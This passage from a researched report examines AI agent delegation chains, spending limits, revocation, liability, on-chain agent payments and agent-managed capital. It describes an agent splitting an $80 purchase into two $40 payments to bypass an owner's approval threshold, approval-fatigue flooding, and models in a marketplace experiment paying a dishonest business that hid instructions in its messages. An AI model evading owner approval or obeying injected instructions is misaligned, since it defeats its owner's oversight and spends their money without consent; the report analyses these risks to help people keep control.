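| Wholesaler to purchasing agent | $500 | Find a supplier that delivers reliably in winter, and keep the search quiet | Buy research and hire other agents until Friday | The reason, which was a shortage last January |
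| Purchasing agent to research agent | $100 | Compare 12 hinge suppliers' delivery records | Buy data until Thursday | The need for secrecy, and the word "winter" |
| Research agent to data seller's agent | $40 | Send average delivery times for these 12 suppliers | None over the rest of the money | The monthly figures |

The seller's agent sends accurate yearly averages, which don't show that one supplier is quick from March to November but three weeks late every January. The wholesaler signs with that supplier. The data company, which also sells to the current supplier, now knows that someone is looking at other suppliers. No agent overspent, and each did what the one before it had asked.

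Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, explain failures like this with the "zone of indifference", a management theory term for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. AI models mostly comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a chain without any agent questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query requests that are allowed but ambiguous. Here, the research agent might have asked whether yearly averages would do. But they warn that too many such queries would cause approval fatigue.

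### How quickly intent wears away

In a simple model, each handover keeps the owner's intent with probability p, independently of the others, so the intent survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.95, it survives three handovers about 86% of the time and five about 77%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation with a 3% loss per handover and gets a total loss of 14% over five handovers and 26% over ten.

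Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated p from 1,012 records of AI agents working together on benchmark tasks. About one brief in 16 went wrong, so p was 0.939, which would leave 73% after five handovers. This is probably too pessimistic, because runs that go wrong tend to involve extra handovers and the calculation treats a misunderstood task as a total loss even if the result is still useful.

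If each handover adds its own risk, runs with more handovers should fail more often. This pattern was clear in the records of one of the five agent systems and weak in another. In the other three, the number of handovers hardly varied between runs, so their records could not be used to test the idea.

Handovers can also fail on the same requests. Suppose 5% of requests are so vague that every agent misreads them in the same way, and agents understand all the others perfectly. A chain of fifty handovers then keeps the intent 95% of the time, just as a single handover does. Agents built on the same model may well share mistakes like this. Handovers can also become less reliable along the chain if later agents have less context. If the chances of success at five handovers are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the intent survives only 57% of the time.

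Checking can help a great deal. If a checker catches and corrects a share c of the misunderstandings at each handover, the chance of keeping the intent becomes:

(p + (1 − p) × c)ⁿ

If each handover keeps the intent with probability p = 0.95, five in a row keep it 77% of the time. A checker that catches 80% of errors makes each handover 99% reliable and raises the figure for five to 95%. A checker that catches only 13.6%, as testers did when Anthropic showed them a dangerous command, would raise it to just 80%.

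The result also depends on what the checker compares the work with. The research agent's brief didn't mention winter, so a checker with only that brief would have approved the yearly averages. The checker needs the wholesaler's original request. If one check of the final result against that request also caught 80% of misunderstandings, it would do about as well as a check at every handover (0.77 + 0.23 × 0.8 ≈ 0.95). It would also cost less, but it would come after the agents had spent the money and given away the secret. Since the checker is often another agent, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one agent in a chain verify the work against an independent source.

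### Authority that can only shrink

Nobody can guarantee that agents will pass on an owner's purpose, so most technical proposals limit the damage instead. Their basic rule is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. A purchasing agent that may spend $500 until Friday can let a research agent spend $100 until Thursday, but not $600 until Sunday. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents in which any attempt to widen the permission, raise the budget or extend the expiry fails a cryptographic check. Each handover must include a written reason, and the protocol allows at most three handovers by default.

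This rule doesn't cap the total. An agent with a $500 limit could hire ten others and give each a $100 limit. Each new limit is below $500, but together they come to $1,000.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment protocol that closes this gap. It reserves each sub-agent's limit from the parent agent's remaining budget and also debits every payment from the parent's budget. If the purchasing agent sets aside $100 of its $500 for a research agent, it has $400 left, and the two can never spend more than $500 between them.

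AESP also limits chains to a depth of five. When a payment breaks the rules, the request for approval always goes to the human owner, along with a list of the agents above the one that asked. A parent agent can't approve it, so a hijacked purchasing agent couldn't authorise its own sub-agents' purchases. But an attacker could exploit approval fatigue by flooding the owner with requests (Wang gives the example of 50 in half an hour), and AESP doesn't yet limit how many an agent can send.

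These limits cover only one owner's agents. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent hires a research agent from another company, AESP treats the research agent as a trading partner, and anything it hires doesn't count towards the five levels. The protocol also assumes that agents can sign payments only through its checks. Wang has written the software but has not yet reported the planned experiments on how many bad payments it stops.

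Giving agents narrower authority does not preserve the purpose of a purchase. Every agent in the hinge example could have obeyed AESP's rules and still bought yearly averages.

### Valid payments that add up to something else

Zhang and colleagues found in their survey of blockchain payments between agents that spending rules mostly apply to each payment separately. Agents can therefore make a series of valid payments that together break the owner's intended limits, by repeating, splitting or carefully timing them.

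Suppose the wholesaler wants to approve any purchase over $50 in person, and the research agent wants a dataset that costs $80. The agent can avoid this approval by buying the data in two halves for $40 each. In a chain, it can have two sub-agents buy one half each, so that neither agent's record looks odd. AESP would keep the $80 within the budget, but its checks wouldn't detect that the wholesaler's approval had been bypassed. Wang acknowledges the general problem, and the planned experiments include about 50 requests that each pass every check but are suspicious together.

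Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that when agents rely on other agents and services, every economically significant step has to stay within the owner's mandate, and that checking whether somebody authorised the account isn't enough. To check every step, an auditor would have to add up payments by purpose across all the agents involved. Zhang and colleagues suggest a shared record that tracks each purchase from the original request to the outcome. This would make such an audit possible, but every company in the chain would have to contribute.

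### Stopping a chain

If the wholesaler realises its mistake and revokes the purchasing agent's authority, the revocation still has to reach the research agent and anyone it has hired.

How much an agent can do before a revocation takes effect depends heavily on how its credentials work. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated agents that perform 100 actions a second. If the credential expired after a minute, an agent could perform 6,000 more actions after its owner revoked it. Sending a cancellation that took five seconds to arrive cut this to 500. A credential that needed renewal after every 50 actions allowed only 50, however fast the agent worked.

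That limit applies to each credential, so three agents in a chain could perform 150 actions between them. The credential should also limit the amount of money spent, because fifty payments of $40 come to $2,000. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another option, in which a sub-agent's credential lapses unless its parent keeps proving that it is still active. Revoking the purchasing agent would then soon cut off every agent below it.

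Stopping agents doesn't necessarily stop the actions they have already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an owner receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the credential and sees the agent's program shut down, but an order already waiting in another company's queue can still go through. In the paper's tests, cancellation alone let such late actions happen. To block them, the system carrying out the action had to refuse anything based on the old authority.

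A2A doesn't provide this. *Airlock* (2026) reports that an operator has to cancel A2A tasks one by one, and that the protocol doesn't guarantee a cancellation will work. Cancelling too much can also do harm, because the research agent may be working for other customers. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking a single link in a chain and leaving an agent active if someone else has validly authorised it.

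Suppose the research agent had committed its whole $100 before the wholesaler revoked its authority.

| Commitment | After revocation | Who is likely to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $40 payment, signed and sent | Goes through | The wholesaler, unless the seller gives a refund |
| $25 in escrow for a custom report | Stays there until the escrow terms release it | The wholesaler if the seller delivers, or the seller if it has started work and the terms allow a refund |
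| $20 allowance that a seller can draw on | Remains available until someone cancels it separately | The wholesaler, if the seller draws on it first |
| $15 order in a queue | Goes through unless the seller or payment service blocks it | The wholesaler |

AESP's emergency freeze has the same limitation. It prevents new signatures but doesn't recall signed payments, money in escrow or allowances. A wholesaler who reacts quickly might save $35 here by cancelling the allowance and getting the queued order blocked.

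### Who pays for the mistake

The bad choice of supplier could cost the wholesaler far more than the research did. Tomašev and colleagues expect liability to follow the contracts, so the wholesaler would claim from the purchasing agent's provider, which would claim from the research agent's provider, and so on. Each provider would be liable to its own customer even if a subcontractor made the mistake.

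Suppose the January delays cost the wholesaler $20,000 in lost sales. If the purchasing agent's provider has capped its liability at $50, the wholesaler bears the other $19,950. If the provider has accepted full liability but can recover only $100 from the research company, the provider bears $19,900. Anyone making a claim also has to know who is responsible for each agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credential that ties an agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited time.

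Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. At certain points, an agent would have to either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human owner for new authority. Since agents can't pay damages, their providers would have to. A provider would then probably restrict which agents its own agents could hire, which would give it more say over where the money goes.

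Stopping a chain of agents raises a similar problem. A company that supplies every agent in the chain can shut them all down at once. If four companies supply them, no single company has that much power, but the owner needs all four to cooperate to stop the whole chain.

### Human subcontractors

Long chains of subcontracting are common in construction. A building's owner hires a main contractor, who hires an electrical firm, which may bring in another crew for part of the wiring. The owner may never meet that crew, but the wiring usually works.

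The main contractor normally answers to the owner for its subcontractors' work. Owners often hold back part of the price until the work passes inspection, and inspectors check the wiring itself, not just the electrician's report. Everyone also works from the same drawings and building code, so no one has to rely on a secondhand account of what the owner wants. A contractor who finds the drawings unclear has good reason to call the architect, because a mistake could mean redoing the work without pay.

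Agent payments lack some of these protections. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 can't hold money until the work passes a check, and that it has no built-in way to reverse a payment. An agent also loses nothing by guessing, unless its provider has to pay for the mistake. But software can record every handover in full, though few builders set it up to do so.

Companies can lose control of chains of human contractors too. After a fire at the Tazreen garment factory in Bangladesh killed more than 100 people in 2012, Walmart said that a supplier had sent work there without its permission. Walmart's authority over its supplier was little use when it didn't know where the work was going. So the length of a chain matters less than whether the owner knows who does the work at the end of it and can hold back payment.

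### How long real chains are, and what to record

Chains of delegation between agents may still be very short in practice. Rong He examined 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In 563 of them (7.8%), the agent handed work to a sub-agent, and no sub-agent in the data handed work to another. These agents were writing software, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for agents that spend money.

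Short chains also have a practical advantage. By the same study's estimate, each extra level loses about 46% of what the agents find out, mostly because they leave things out when they summarise, and two or three levels are best for typical tasks. Some of what they leave out is surely useless, and longer chains will become more attractive if models get better at briefing each other and summarising.

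Three records would show whether owners are losing control as this happens:

- **Depth.** This is the number of agents between the owner and the final payment, including agents that other companies supplied.
- **Share of money spent at each depth.** Each dollar should count once, when it leaves the chain. If the purchasing agent pays sellers $300 itself and the research agent pays $40, then 88% of the money leaves at the first level and 12% at the second. Counting the transfers between agents as well would inflate the total.
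- **Time for a stop order to reach the end.** The clock runs from the owner's order to the last payment that goes through under the old authority. If a company in the chain can't confirm that it has stopped, the result should be "unknown", as in Zhu and Wang's procedure.

Firms could measure how long a chain of agents takes to stop by rehearsing with budgets of a few dollars. The chain's depth alone would be a poor measure of control, since an owner who can stop five agents in two seconds has more control than one who needs a day to stop two. Lost control would be a more likely explanation for rising AI spending if agents deep in the chain spent a growing share of the money while stop orders took longer to reach them. If only the provider could stop a chain quickly, that would suggest control had moved to the provider.

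## Payments between agents with no human buyer or seller

A payment between two agents can still serve a person, even if no person is present on either side. Growth in this kind of trade could mean that machines are forming an economy of their own, in which people hardly matter, but most published figures don't show whether the payments serve people.

### Two payments of one cent

Suppose the hardware wholesaler's research agent pays a data company's agent one cent for a hinge supplier's delivery times. The payment serves a person's request, because the wholesaler asked for a reliable supplier, even though agents handle both sides of the transaction. Now suppose a man who runs a small online service has a script move one cent between two of his own wallets to raise the service's place in a public ranking. Nobody outside his business gets anything for the money.

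On a blockchain, both payments appear as a cent of USDC moving between two addresses, even though only the wholesaler's payment has a real customer behind it.

The man with the script still controls his money, though, and is pretending to have customers. A payment that serves no outside want would support the case for lost control only if no person had staged it. For example, an agent might sell reports to other agents and spend the earnings on theirs, with nobody reading any of them.

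### Following the money out of the group

x402 is the easiest place to look for such an economy, because public blockchains record its payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined x402 on Base over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each.

Even counting x402 payments was difficult, because nothing on the blockchain labels them as such. Ling and colleagues counted USDC transfers that used the right kind of signed authorisation and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. Counting every transfer with such an authorisation would have given $772 million, and counting everything the submitting addresses ever sent would have given $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402.

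They then tested whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group:

1. They identified who signed each payment. The address that submits a payment belongs to the facilitator, so it doesn't reveal the payer.
2. They traced where the payer's wallet got its money. Wallets that shared an unusual source of funds and paid the same recipient counted as one linked group, as did batches of wallets with suspiciously similar addresses. A large exchange didn't count as a shared source, because it funds thousands of strangers.
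3. They followed the recipient's money. If it went back to the wallet that had funded the payers, the "sales" had only moved money in a circle. No ordinary x402 sale requires that return transfer.

| What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
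| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group known to include the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Three wallets made more than 90% of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest linked group pays into a service called lnpay. One wallet sent $40 or $50 each to 337 others, which then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main wallet. That wallet took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to where the money started. Because the remaining $6,917 left the group, Ling and colleagues classify these payments as internal, not fictitious. They make no claim about anyone's intentions. A company that holds wallets for its customers could produce internal payments while recording real sales, much as a card processor keeps its own ledger.

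Independent trade is therefore worth somewhere between $187,861 and $20,258,746. The upper figure includes everything that isn't provably fictitious. The lower figure includes only money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue from a payer with no known link to that service. The true figure could be well above $187,861, because many real sellers may not be in the catalogue. But the market within the catalogue doesn't look busy. Its 25,163 offers on Base lead to only 811 recipients, of which 249 have ever earned $10 or more.

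Ling and colleagues also mapped which wallets paid which. The map consists mostly of separate clusters in which many wallets pay one central wallet, and money rarely flows back or onward through x402. If agents were supporting themselves by trading with one another, many wallets would both earn and spend. The map doesn't rule out that a self-sustaining machine economy already exists on x402, since an agent could earn in one wallet and spend from another, but it is the best available evidence against it.

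### Why bots defeat the usual fraud tests

Investigators often recognise fake trading by its mechanical patterns, but genuine x402 customers are also machines and can produce the same patterns. An honest agent may make thousands of payments at regular intervals through the night, each for exactly $0.001 because that is what the seller charges. It may also share a source of funds with hundreds of other agents if one company runs wallets for all their owners. Some fraud tests look for odd prices or bids, but most x402 payments are plain transfers that don't include any.

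The time of day when payments occur still gives a little evidence of whether people are involved. Ling and colleagues scored how unevenly each frequent payer's activity was spread over 24 hours, with 0 meaning perfectly even. The median was 0.79 for payers at catalogued services with no known operator behind them, 0.12 for payers in linked groups and 0.08 for those making fictitious payments. Agents don't sleep, so the daily rhythm probably comes from people making requests. But an agent that checks hinge prices every hour would score close to 0, even if its owner read every result.

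Faking customers is also nearly free. Recording a payment on Base costs about a quarter of a cent in network fees, which the facilitator normally pays. At that rate, the fees for all 136.7 million payments come to about $355,583. A second estimate, which sampled fees from different months, gives $142,996. The operator needs some money to send around but gets nearly all of it back. The fake payments can raise the operator's place in public rankings based on the number of payments, or attract buyers to a digital token by making it look active.

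The number of payments is therefore a poor measure of how much agents are buying. Anyone could double it by paying less than half a million dollars in fees.

### The companies in the middle

Most x402 payments go through very few facilitators. On the Base blockchain, Coinbase relayed 64% of them, and the three largest facilitators together relayed 89%. On the Solana blockchain, Dexter relayed 68%.

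This concentration is easy to miss because the 30 facilitators on Base use 129 addresses between them. Nine of the busiest addresses each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments. Independent competitors would be very unlikely to have such equal shares, and Ling and colleagues conclude that one company was dividing its own traffic evenly among them.

Coinbase began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and x402 activity immediately began its largest lasting fall. Some big groups of wallets shut down in the same month, so the fee may not be the only cause. If it was the main cause, one company's price change reduced agent payments more than anything the agents' owners did. That would modestly support the view that control is moving to intermediaries. But x402 is open to other facilitators, so a seller who dislikes Coinbase's terms can use a competitor.

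### Why the published totals disagree

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis published a much more optimistic account in October 2026. It counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the same report, puts the total at more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million when other blockchains are included. Answers from AI models were the largest category of purchase.

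Chainalysis's count for Base is close to Ling and colleagues', so they disagree mainly about how to interpret the payments. Chainalysis found that the typical wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025, and that about 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this to suggest that developers are using agents for continuing work. That may well be true of some wallets, but a script that funds its own customers would produce the same pattern. In one group that Ling and colleagues found, the main wallet got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

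TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, tried to estimate how much of the money agents had really spent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) starts with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.6 million.

Hodge then uses two tests to identify AI agents. The looser test requires payments that average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5% of the $25.6 million (about $1.9 million) by the looser test and 0.6% (about $154,000) by the stricter one.

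These tests could easily miss real agents. Hodge treats a repeated price as a sign of an ordinary script, but Ling and colleagues expect honest agents to pay the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that an agent with a single job would fail the test.

The low end of Hodge's range is close to Ling and colleagues' $187,861, but the two figures measure different things. Hodge checks whether an AI agent was paying, while Ling and colleagues check whether the money reached someone other than the payer. A farmer's simple script that buys a weather forecast every morning isn't an AI agent, but it serves a person and pays a real seller. Neither method can show that a person asked for the purchase.

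Other published totals depend heavily on how much suspicious activity the analysts removed. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted figure of $15.0 million since May 2025. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing x402's own website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain, and filtering out self-dealing reduced this to $1.6 million. Levine works for an investment firm that wants agent payments to grow, which makes the low figure more credible.

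Some reports use raw totals without such a warning. KPMG's *The next era of payments* lists 161 million transactions and 417,010 "buyers" as of February 2026. Ling and colleagues attribute more than half of the payments on Base to three operators.

### A fall of 93%

In September, Adams (2026) reported in American Banker's *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that x402 volume had fallen 93% during the year. This is compatible with Chainalysis's growing total, which is cumulative and so rises with every new payment, even when monthly volume is falling.

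Other sources also show large falls, though the size depends on the measure and the starting date. BeInCrypto cites data from the analytics firm Artemis showing that daily payments fell 92%, from about 731,000 in December 2025 to 57,000 in February 2026. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* also uses Artemis data, and reports that the monthly value fell 77% between November and May, while the number of payments in May was only about 40% below its December peak. Cryptopolitan's figures imply a 96% fall in weekly value, from just over $10 million in the record week of November to about $368,000 across four blockchains in a week of August.

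Payment counts differ widely even for a single month. For December 2025, CryptoSlate gives 4.85 million, BeInCrypto's daily average implies about 22.7 million, and Ling and colleagues count 43.0 million on Base alone. Different rules for removing suspicious payments probably explain much of the gap.

The fall is weak evidence that owners tried agents and then withdrew the agents' authority. Much of the peak activity came from transfers within a single wallet or between wallets in the same group, and it ended when a few operators switched off their scripts. Real purchases could have grown throughout 2026 without changing the total much.

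### A register full of empty entries

Lists of agents are as easy to inflate as lists of payments. ERC-8004 is a public standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain and lets the agent's customers rate it, so that agents can check unfamiliar agents before paying them. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it there and on two other blockchains until 13 May.

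By then it had more than 170,000 registered agents. Only about 12,000 of them (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base) had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Most of the others were placeholders, and owners had registered some of these in batches of up to 182.

The ratings were no better. On Base, 90.6% of reviewers showed signs of working together under false identities, as did 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain. Without the reviews from those accounts, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid ratings. Faking or ruining an agent's reputation cost a median of less than six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on Base and BNB Smart Chain.

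This weakens Hodge's stricter test, which accepts registration as one sign that a payer is an agent. It could also cost owners money. If the wholesaler's agent chose a data seller by its ratings, it might be relying on reviews the seller wrote.

The register had grown to about 1.7 million entries by late 2026, and 12% of them had a readable description, according to ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*. ASPERN could match only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses to a named agent.

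### Markets where researchers know what people want

In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some AI agents represented simulated customers and others represented businesses. A customer might want, for example, a restaurant with particular dishes. The agents searched, negotiated and paid without human help, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers had set every customer's wishes, which a blockchain doesn't record, so they could calculate how well each purchase met them.

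With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but outcomes got much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering something better. Some models, including GPT-4o, sent their payments to a dishonest business that hid instructions in its messages.

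In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real people's belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with each other without asking for further approval and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. Those with the stronger model got better deals, but both groups rated their deals about equally fair.

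In both markets, agents did all the trading, but every purchase began with something a customer wanted. Such a market can still serve people badly. If speed matters more than quality, a restaurant can win more customers by replying faster than by cooking better, so its owner may invest in speed instead of food. *Project Deal* shows a different problem: some people lost money to others because their agents were weaker, and they didn't notice. That could make wealth more unequal, though people would still own it.

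Both experiments were small and used models that are now old. Every agent also had a customer to serve, so the experiments can't show what agents would trade if nobody had asked them for anything.

### Tracing a payment back to a request

A rise in payments between agents would be good evidence of real buying if the number of separate payers also rose and more of the money reached unrelated sellers. On Base, however, active payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920.

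A rise in payments between agents would suggest that the economy was becoming detached from people only if the agents were also paying with money earned from other agents, for things that no person asked for or used. Chainalysis's finding about repeat deposits may be evidence against this. If most of those deposits come from owners, the agents depend on people's money, because an agent that could cover its spending from its earnings wouldn't need them.

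To find out whom a payment served, an investigator would need several records:

- the person's original request, signed before any agent spent money on it
- a reference to that request, which every agent in the chain attaches to its payments
- proof that the seller delivered something and that the result went back towards the person who asked
- the owners at both ends, to catch people who buy from themselves
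- the source of the money, whether an owner's deposit or the agent's own earnings

AP2's signed mandates could supply the request, but a basic x402 payment carries none of these records. ERC-8004 reviews have an optional field for proof of payment, but Xiong and colleagues found that reviews are rarely linked to a transaction anyone can verify. Publishing the references would also reveal private business. The wholesaler wanted to keep its search for a new supplier quiet, and a public link between its request and every data purchase would expose it. An independent auditor would therefore have to see the records in confidence.

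The auditor could trace a sample instead of every payment. Of 1,000 payments drawn at random from Ling and colleagues' data, about 850 would be fictitious or internal to a linked group, leaving about 150 to trace outside those groups. If the auditor sampled 1,000 dollars at random instead, about 290 would be left to trace.

Some payments would be traceable to a real request so broad that it explains very little about why they were made. If an owner once told an agent to "make money", everything the agent has bought since can count as serving that request, including things the owner would never have chosen.

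## Capital that agents reinvest without new instructions

An investing agent, unlike a shopping agent, can reinvest its gains, so the money it manages may grow for decades without its owner deciding to give it more. If people ever lost control of much of the world's wealth through inaction, it would probably happen this way.

### How fast the agents' share could grow

Suppose agents earn a return of r a year on the capital they manage and pay out d a year to people, while total wealth grows at g a year. As long as the agents' share of total wealth is small, it changes over t years by a factor of about:

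exp((r − d − g)t)

Going from 0.1% of wealth to 10% means growing 100-fold, which takes about 4.6 ÷ (r − d − g) years.

| Return (r) | Payout (d) | Growth of total wealth (g) | Time from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 3% | 66 years |
| 30% | 0% | 3% | 17 years |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 230 years |
| 10% | 7% | 3% | Never, because the share stays constant |

Payouts, including owners' withdrawals and taxes, affect a fund's growth as much as returns do. A fund that earns 10% and pays out 7% grows by only 3%, so its share of total capital doesn't rise unless other capital grows more slowly than that.

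Returns of 30% are unlikely to last. A strategy that exploits small pricing errors may work with $1 million, but with $1 billion the agent's own orders would move prices against it, and rival agents would copy it. The return on all wealth also limits how much agents can earn as their share grows. Suppose all wealth together earns 5% a year. If agents hold a tenth of it and earn 30%, everyone else earns about 2.2%. If agents hold half and still earn 30%, everyone else loses 20% a year. People would surely move their money or stop trading with the agents long before that. AI might instead raise the return on all wealth, but then g would also rise, and the agents' share would grow more slowly for any given r.

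### Who can take the money out

Suppose a woman gives an agent $10,000 to invest and the money earns 10% a year. If she withdraws each year's gain, she gets $1,000 a year, and the agent still manages $10,000 after 30 years.

If she never withdraws anything, the agent manages about $174,000 by then. She still owns it all and can close the account in a minute. Whether she has effective control depends on why she leaves the money alone. She may read every statement and be delighted, or she may have forgotten the account exists, and the balance would be the same in both cases.

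Even if an owner forgets about her money, a person usually has to decide what happens to it when she retires, divorces or dies. Heirs divide the estate, and governments may tax it.

Suppose she had put the $10,000 under the control of a program that nobody could change or stop. The program would never retire or have heirs, so it could go on indefinitely without paying anything out.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain why blockchains make this easier than banks do. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and send money) operates without a bank, and in most cases even its creator cannot alter it.

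But Marino and Juels also describe where people keep some control. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can refuse a customer, and companies that issue stablecoins such as USDC can freeze them. An agent also needs a computer to run on, and the computer's owner can usually turn it off. A fund that nobody could stop would have to avoid all these companies, which would limit what it could buy. The more realistic danger is a fund that people could stop only with the help of several companies in different countries.

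### Older fortunes that nobody could touch

Lawmakers have worried about funds that reinvest their own income for more than two centuries. When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his fortune, roughly £600,000, in a trust that had to reinvest its income until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandchildren then living had died. Contemporaries calculated that it could reach tens of millions of pounds. The courts upheld the will, but in 1800 Parliament passed the Accumulations Act, which limited how long later trusts could accumulate income, in many cases to 21 years.

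At 5% a year, the £600,000 in Thellusson's trust would have grown to about £11 million in 60 years. But lawyers' fees and bad management reduced it so much that when the trust ended in the 1850s, his heirs received little more than the original sum. This is a reason not to take the table above literally.

English judges found another remedy in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). A will told trustees to reinvest the dividends on some shares until the heir turned 25. He asked for the shares at 21, and the court gave them to him. Under the rule named after the case, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can end it, whatever its creator wanted.

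Perpetual foundations have no such beneficiaries, so the US Congress set a minimum payout instead. Since 1969 it has required private foundations to distribute money every year, and most must now pay out about 5% of their investment assets. A foundation that earns 8% and pays out 5% in an economy growing at 3% keeps a constant share of wealth.

Some of these limits have since loosened. The giant fortunes that Parliament feared had mostly failed to appear by 2010, when England dropped the restriction on accumulation for most new private trusts but kept one for charities. Several US states now allow trusts that last forever.

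All these remedies depend on a trustee or director whom a court can order to act. They would work well for an agent that invests through a broker. If a program has no trustee, a court would have to act through the exchanges, stablecoin issuers and hosting companies that the program uses. Lawmakers could make this less necessary by acting while the funds are small, for instance by requiring owners to renew an investing agent's mandate every five years. Renewal would take a minute, and if an owner forgot about a fund, it would have to stop trading and hold the money for them.

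### How much money agents manage

Ordinary investors can now let AI agents trade for them. Robinhood counted agentic trading among 17 new products it had launched, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on its third-quarter earnings call. Chen's *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries* (2026) reports that eligible Interactive Brokers clients can authorise agents to trade shares and options without having to confirm each order themselves. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who build trading algorithms with AI or hand their portfolios to agents.

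Professional traders are more sceptical. They told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. (They would say that, of course.)

Neither broker appears to have published how much money agents manage for its customers. This is a serious gap, because those accounts could easily hold more than all the agent funds on blockchains. The account owners can, however, sell everything and withdraw the cash.

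Blockchain funds are easier to see, but estimates of their size disagree. DWF Labs, a cryptocurrency investor, puts the total that users have deposited directly with agents at just over $39 million. Cambrian Network counts $12 million on Base, $7 million on Arbitrum and $417,000 on Ethereum. Estimates also differ for a single company, Giza. DefiLlama's *Giza* shows $31.5 million in late 2025, while *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) gives $6.9 million for 30 November 2025.

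ASPERN gives a far larger figure for vaults, which are pools of deposits that a program or manager invests. In late October 2026, it found $4.49 billion in 344 vaults that showed signs of automated trading but did not declare it. Another 2,266 vaults that either declared that software ran them or used a platform built for software held only $927,400 in total, an average of about $409 each.

AI agents probably don't control most of the $4.49 billion in the sense that matters here. Automated trading can follow fixed rules, and Cambrian Network reports that hard-coded programs are still the norm for moving money because they are more reliable and easier to audit. Someone who writes every rule in advance delegates much less than someone who tells a language model to make money.

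Households worldwide own very roughly $500 trillion, so $39 million is about 0.000008% of their wealth. Reinvestment alone would take about 200 years to bring that share to 10% at annual returns of 10%, or 52 years at returns of 30%. Starting from $4.49 billion, it would take about 133 or 35 years. For now, the agents' share depends much more on how much money people decide to deposit than on compounding.

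Trading volume is an even worse guide to how much capital agents manage. DWF Labs reports that Giza's first agent product managed over $19 million and generated over $4 billion of volume, so the volume figure counts each dollar about 200 times on average.

### What the agents have earned

The best study of agent-run funds found little independent trading and heavy losses for the public. Yu and colleagues surveyed more than 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects and chose ten that offered investment agents. Only three actively traded pooled money, while two followed passive strategies and five gave advice or simulated trades. Even where wallets were public, the researchers could not tell whether an agent or a person had started a trade. One development team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

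They also traced the money in 11 projects that had each sold a token to the public. By early 2026, the projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million, at least on paper, while the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens were down $191.7 million. Among the wallets that made a profit, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. The tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks.

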